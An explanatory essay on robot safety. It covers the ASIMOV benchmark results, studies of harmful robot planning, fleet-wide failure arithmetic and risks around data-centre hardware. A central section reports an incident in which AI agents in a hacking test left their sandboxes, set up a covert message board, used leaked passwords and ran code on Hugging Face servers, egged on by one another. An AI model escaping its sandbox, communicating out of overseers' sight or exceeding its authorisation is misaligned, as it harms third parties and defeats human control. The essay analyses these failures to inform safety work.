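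DeepMind introduced its ASIMOV benchmark in March 2025 to test semantic safety. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro both scored about 90 percent on questions based on hospital-reported injuries, compared with 49 percent for random answers. The researchers also gave models written rules, which they called a constitution. The choice of rules made a small difference. Gemini scored 87.6 percent with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and 90.9 percent with rules from the AI company Anthropic.

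*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0. The researchers used AI models to turn injury reports from American emergency rooms into written scenes and short videos. In one scene, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's case in his mouth, and the model being tested has to name the danger and judge whether telling the grandmother would help. Five people labeled each scene and video, and the researchers removed cases on which the labelers disagreed too much.

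A third part tests whether a model respects the limits of a particular robot. The instructions might give the robot's lifting limits as 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with both. The model then has to point to the objects in a picture that the robot can safely lift.

| Task in ASIMOV-2.0 | Test material | Results for models of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the likely injury | 319 written scenes | 92.3% on average for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
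| Judge how an action changes the risk | The same scenes | 74% for the top models |
| Recognize a risk on video | 287 videos | Worse than on text, by 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Pick the last moment to prevent the injury | The same videos | Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second in 56% of videos |
| Respect the robot's physical limits | 164 images | Models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

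The models were good at identifying dangers in general but much worse at judging what a given body could safely do. A planner with this weakness might correctly identify that a falling server can crush a foot and still tell the robot to lift one that is too heavy for it. Smaller models, fast enough to run inside a robot, generally did worse. All the models improved with more time to reason, but a robot can take that time only before it acts, not while a child is running toward it.

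Those models are now more than a year old. In July 2026 DeepMind added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a planner while it directs a robot policy. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the planner has to refuse tasks that break the operating rules, trigger a stop when a person comes too close or the hardware fails, withhold tasks the policy probably cannot do, and ask for help when an instruction is unclear. DeepMind's launch announcements give no overall score.

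They do include two related tests, and Utomo's post lists the results:

| Model | Followed safety instructions | Human proximity test, 1 meter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (April 2026) | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (July 2026) | 97.9% | 93.0% |

DeepMind's robot planner improved greatly in about four months. OpenAI's general model had already beaten the planner's older version without being specialized for robots, which gives some support to Altman's bet on a better "brain". OpenAI has since released stronger models.

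These scores are still too low for a planner to be the main protection against collisions. If people came near a robot 50 times in a shift and every error meant a missed person, a 93 percent score would mean three or four misses per shift. The planner's live-video version also accepts only one image per second, Utomo notes, and a walking person can cover more than the one meter tested between images. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes an earlier model's ability to stop near people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system." The terms for the new planner, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), rule out safety-critical work, such as in healthcare and transportation.

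### Harmful requests and ordinary accidents

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Hundt and colleagues asked several language models how a robot should treat people with different religions, nationalities and disabilities, and which tasks it should accept. Every model approved at least one task that could seriously harm someone, such as taking away a person's wheelchair or cane. Some models also proposed treating people worse because of who they were.

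The experiment used text rather than physical robots, and the models are several generations old, so its failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. But it covered discrimination, which tests based on hospital injuries would miss. A robot could pass every injury test and still help some household members less than others. People can also get a model to accept harmful requests it would normally refuse, so a good score with cooperative users doesn't guarantee safe behavior with hostile ones.

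Many accidents happen without a harmful request. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) gives the examples of a faucet left running and a flammable object left near heat. Refusing the task would not help, because the request is harmless and the danger arises during the task. The robot has to notice the running faucet and turn it off at the right time, before it treats the task as finished. The paper's method turns general safety norms into specific rules tied to actions the robot can take, so that a rule comes up just before the robot needs it.

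Other new benchmarks also test more than refusal. *CAPSafe* (2026) tests reasoning about whether actions and plans are safe in their context, and *EmbodiSafety* (2026) covers both understanding a risk and responding to it. These benchmarks are more relevant to a home robot than a list of forbidden commands, since most families will never give such a command.

*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, argues that the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark is necessary but does not certify a whole system or determine what a particular robot is permitted to do at a particular site. For example, a model may correctly identify high voltage as dangerous, but only the owner of a data center can decide which cabinets the robot may open.

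### Do the layers add up?

DeepMind compares its safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but an accident happens only when the holes line up. For two layers, the chance that both fail is:

*P*(both fail) = *P*(first fails) × *P*(second fails when the first has failed)

Suppose a planner misses 7 percent of the people who come near, and a separate laser scanner misses one in 10,000. If the failures are unrelated, both will miss the same person 7 times in a million. If the second layer is instead a program that uses the planner's camera, sunlight on the lens can make both fail at once. The separate scanner therefore adds much more protection than a second program that looks at the same images.

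The drain cleaner is a harder case because a robot has less backup for mistakes of meaning than for collisions. A scanner can't detect that a cupboard is the wrong one, so the second factor in the formula is 1 and the risk depends entirely on the planner. Developers could have another AI model review each plan, but models trained on similar data may miss the same errors, and an overconfident reviewer may approve a bad plan.

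### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's most relevant experience comes from software. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's AI agents, models that work through a task step by step using software tools, left their test environment in July 2026. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. They ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet and apart from each other.

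The agents could install software through a shared server, and in May some of them began using it as a message board by leaving files there for others to read. OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July without recognizing what the message board meant. Within days, the agents had a new one and access to the internet.

The test gave the agents a reason to keep going. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. On July 10 an agent found exposed Hugging Face passwords online and shared them. The agents then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Most already had the right answer to their task but wrongly believed the grader would require more, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

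OpenAI attributes the behavior partly to reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the designers did not intend. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes an agent that pursued its objective much too far. That explanation fits the evidence better than hostility toward people. The agents also influenced each other. One recognized that it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system but did so after another agent posted "GO" on a shared board, while others that read the board refused to take part.

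Altman told Shontell that the incident led to the company's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy. He resisted calling it a total loss of control but said none of it should have happened. OpenAI paused some training, isolated its test computers more strictly and extended its automatic monitoring of the models' written reasoning. According to Constantin, Altman said on *Cheeky Pint* in October that sandboxes work only "to a point" against AI far smarter than people.

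### What a software incident can tell us about robots

The incident is weak evidence of how often a robot would misbehave, because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack and had given them fewer safeguards than its customers' models have. In a later test, the protections that ChatGPT uses cut the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Software agents can also try thousands of attacks quickly and out of sight, while a robot has one body, moves at walking pace and fails visibly. For now, clumsiness also limits what a robot could do if its planner went wrong. DeepMind's latest policy picked up objects from the floor in only 45.7 percent of attempts.

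But some of the causes could carry over. The agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks, and a robot with the same habit might force open a locked cabinet instead of reporting that it could not open it. OpenAI says it now rewards models for stopping safely or asking for clarification, and ASIMOV-Agentic tests for the same behavior. Trust between agents also matters, because DeepMind already has robots that divide a job among themselves. If one robot wrongly reports that a rack is switched off, another robot that trusts the report could cut the power to a working rack.

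Response times are a clearer difference. OpenAI's new rules give staff who receive a severe alert up to 30 minutes to show that it is false before they are expected to pause the activity. That may be quick enough for a software test, but a toppling robot reaches the floor in about a second. People reading alerts could stop a robot from repeating a mistake, but the safety controller would have to handle the first one.

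Robots could also be the target of such a break-in. Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behavior inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. The agents got into systems that nobody had meant to connect to their test, and they could reach a warehouse's robot control system in the same way. An attacker of this kind could control even a robot without a good planner, as long as it had a way to send the robot commands.

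### A robot that can touch the hardware

In a data center, a robot could reach the computers that run AI models, possibly including its own planner. Much of computer security depends on how hardware is physically set up, such as having no cable between two networks. A robot that swaps cables could connect those networks by mistake or on instructions from another program. It could also remove a drive that holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. OpenAI responded to the July incident partly by isolating networks and tightening control of its weights. The same rules would need to cover robots with access to the racks.

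Switching off the power is the last resort if an AI system misbehaves, so people must be able to reach the switches without a robot's help. No AI model is publicly known to have used a robot to protect itself or copy its weights. A planner is much more likely to misread a label and unplug the wrong server. The same precautions help with both problems. The owner can run the planner on computers that its robots cannot reach, lock the racks that are not due for repair, and have separate cameras record what the robots do. Altman's self-replicating data centers would make these precautions harder, because robots would also build the racks and install the locks.

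A home robot is far from any such hardware, but its users have no training. A technician will say which cable to replace, while a parent may say "put that stuff away" and expect the robot to know what "stuff" means. Children and guests will give it orders too. The planner has to decide whose requests to follow and when to ask for clarification, and if it asks too often, the family will stop using it.

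### One mistake in ten thousand robots

Robots that share one model can all make the same mistake on the same day, much as the Coco delivery robots did in Chicago. The expected number of accidents per day from a shared fault is:

accidents per day = *N* × *h* × *r*

A fleet of *N* robots, each working *h* hours a day with an accident rate of *r* per robot-hour, would average *Nhr* accidents a day. Suppose an update makes robots mishandle one kind of bottle, causing one accident every 10,000 robot-hours. A fleet of 10,000 robots working ten hours a day would average ten such accidents a day.

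If the maker first installed the update on 100 robots, those robots would have one accident every ten days on average. A 30-day trial would have a 95 percent chance of revealing the fault, with about three accidents expected in that time. Trying updates on a few robots first therefore limits the number of accidents, but only if the trial includes the situation that causes them. A test in July will not show how robots behave around a Christmas tree with lit candles, which thousands of them may encounter in the same week in December.

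Sharing a model also has an advantage, because a correction can reach every robot at once. The maker has to be able to undo an update quickly and keep older versions that it knows are safer. It also needs a way to stop the robots that does not depend on the model, if the model is faulty.

### Do restricted workplaces make the model safer?

Starting in fenced-off workplaces reduces the number of people a robot can hurt and prevents some mistakes. A data center has no toddlers or medicine and few other objects, so many errors of judgment cannot happen there. The owner can also limit the robot to a short list of approved tasks, which leaves the planner less to misinterpret.

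A year of swapping cables in a data center would reveal worn joints, bad grips and faults in the safety controller. It would not make the model itself safer, and it would provide almost no evidence about how the planner responds to a child's request. A company that then moved its robots into homes would have to test the planner's judgment there almost from scratch.

Fencing robots off from people does little about shared faults, since the fenced robots can run the same software update as any others. In a data center, it also increases the risk to AI hardware, because the robot works next to the racks with fewer people to see what it does, and a fence doesn't block a network connection. A car factory with the same fences would protect people about as well without giving the robot access to computers that run AI models. If OpenAI wants to begin in data centers, it will need limits on what the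 robots can open and connect, as well as fences to protect staff.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has published a safety policy for robots. Its August account of the Hugging Face incident sets out new rules for training and testing models but does not mention robots. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the company's general policy for severe risks, tracked biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but had no category for injuries by robots. OpenAI was advertising for a lead safety engineer for robotics in August 2026, so it may still be at an early stage of deciding who is allowed to command its robots, which tasks they must refuse and who can stop a fleet.
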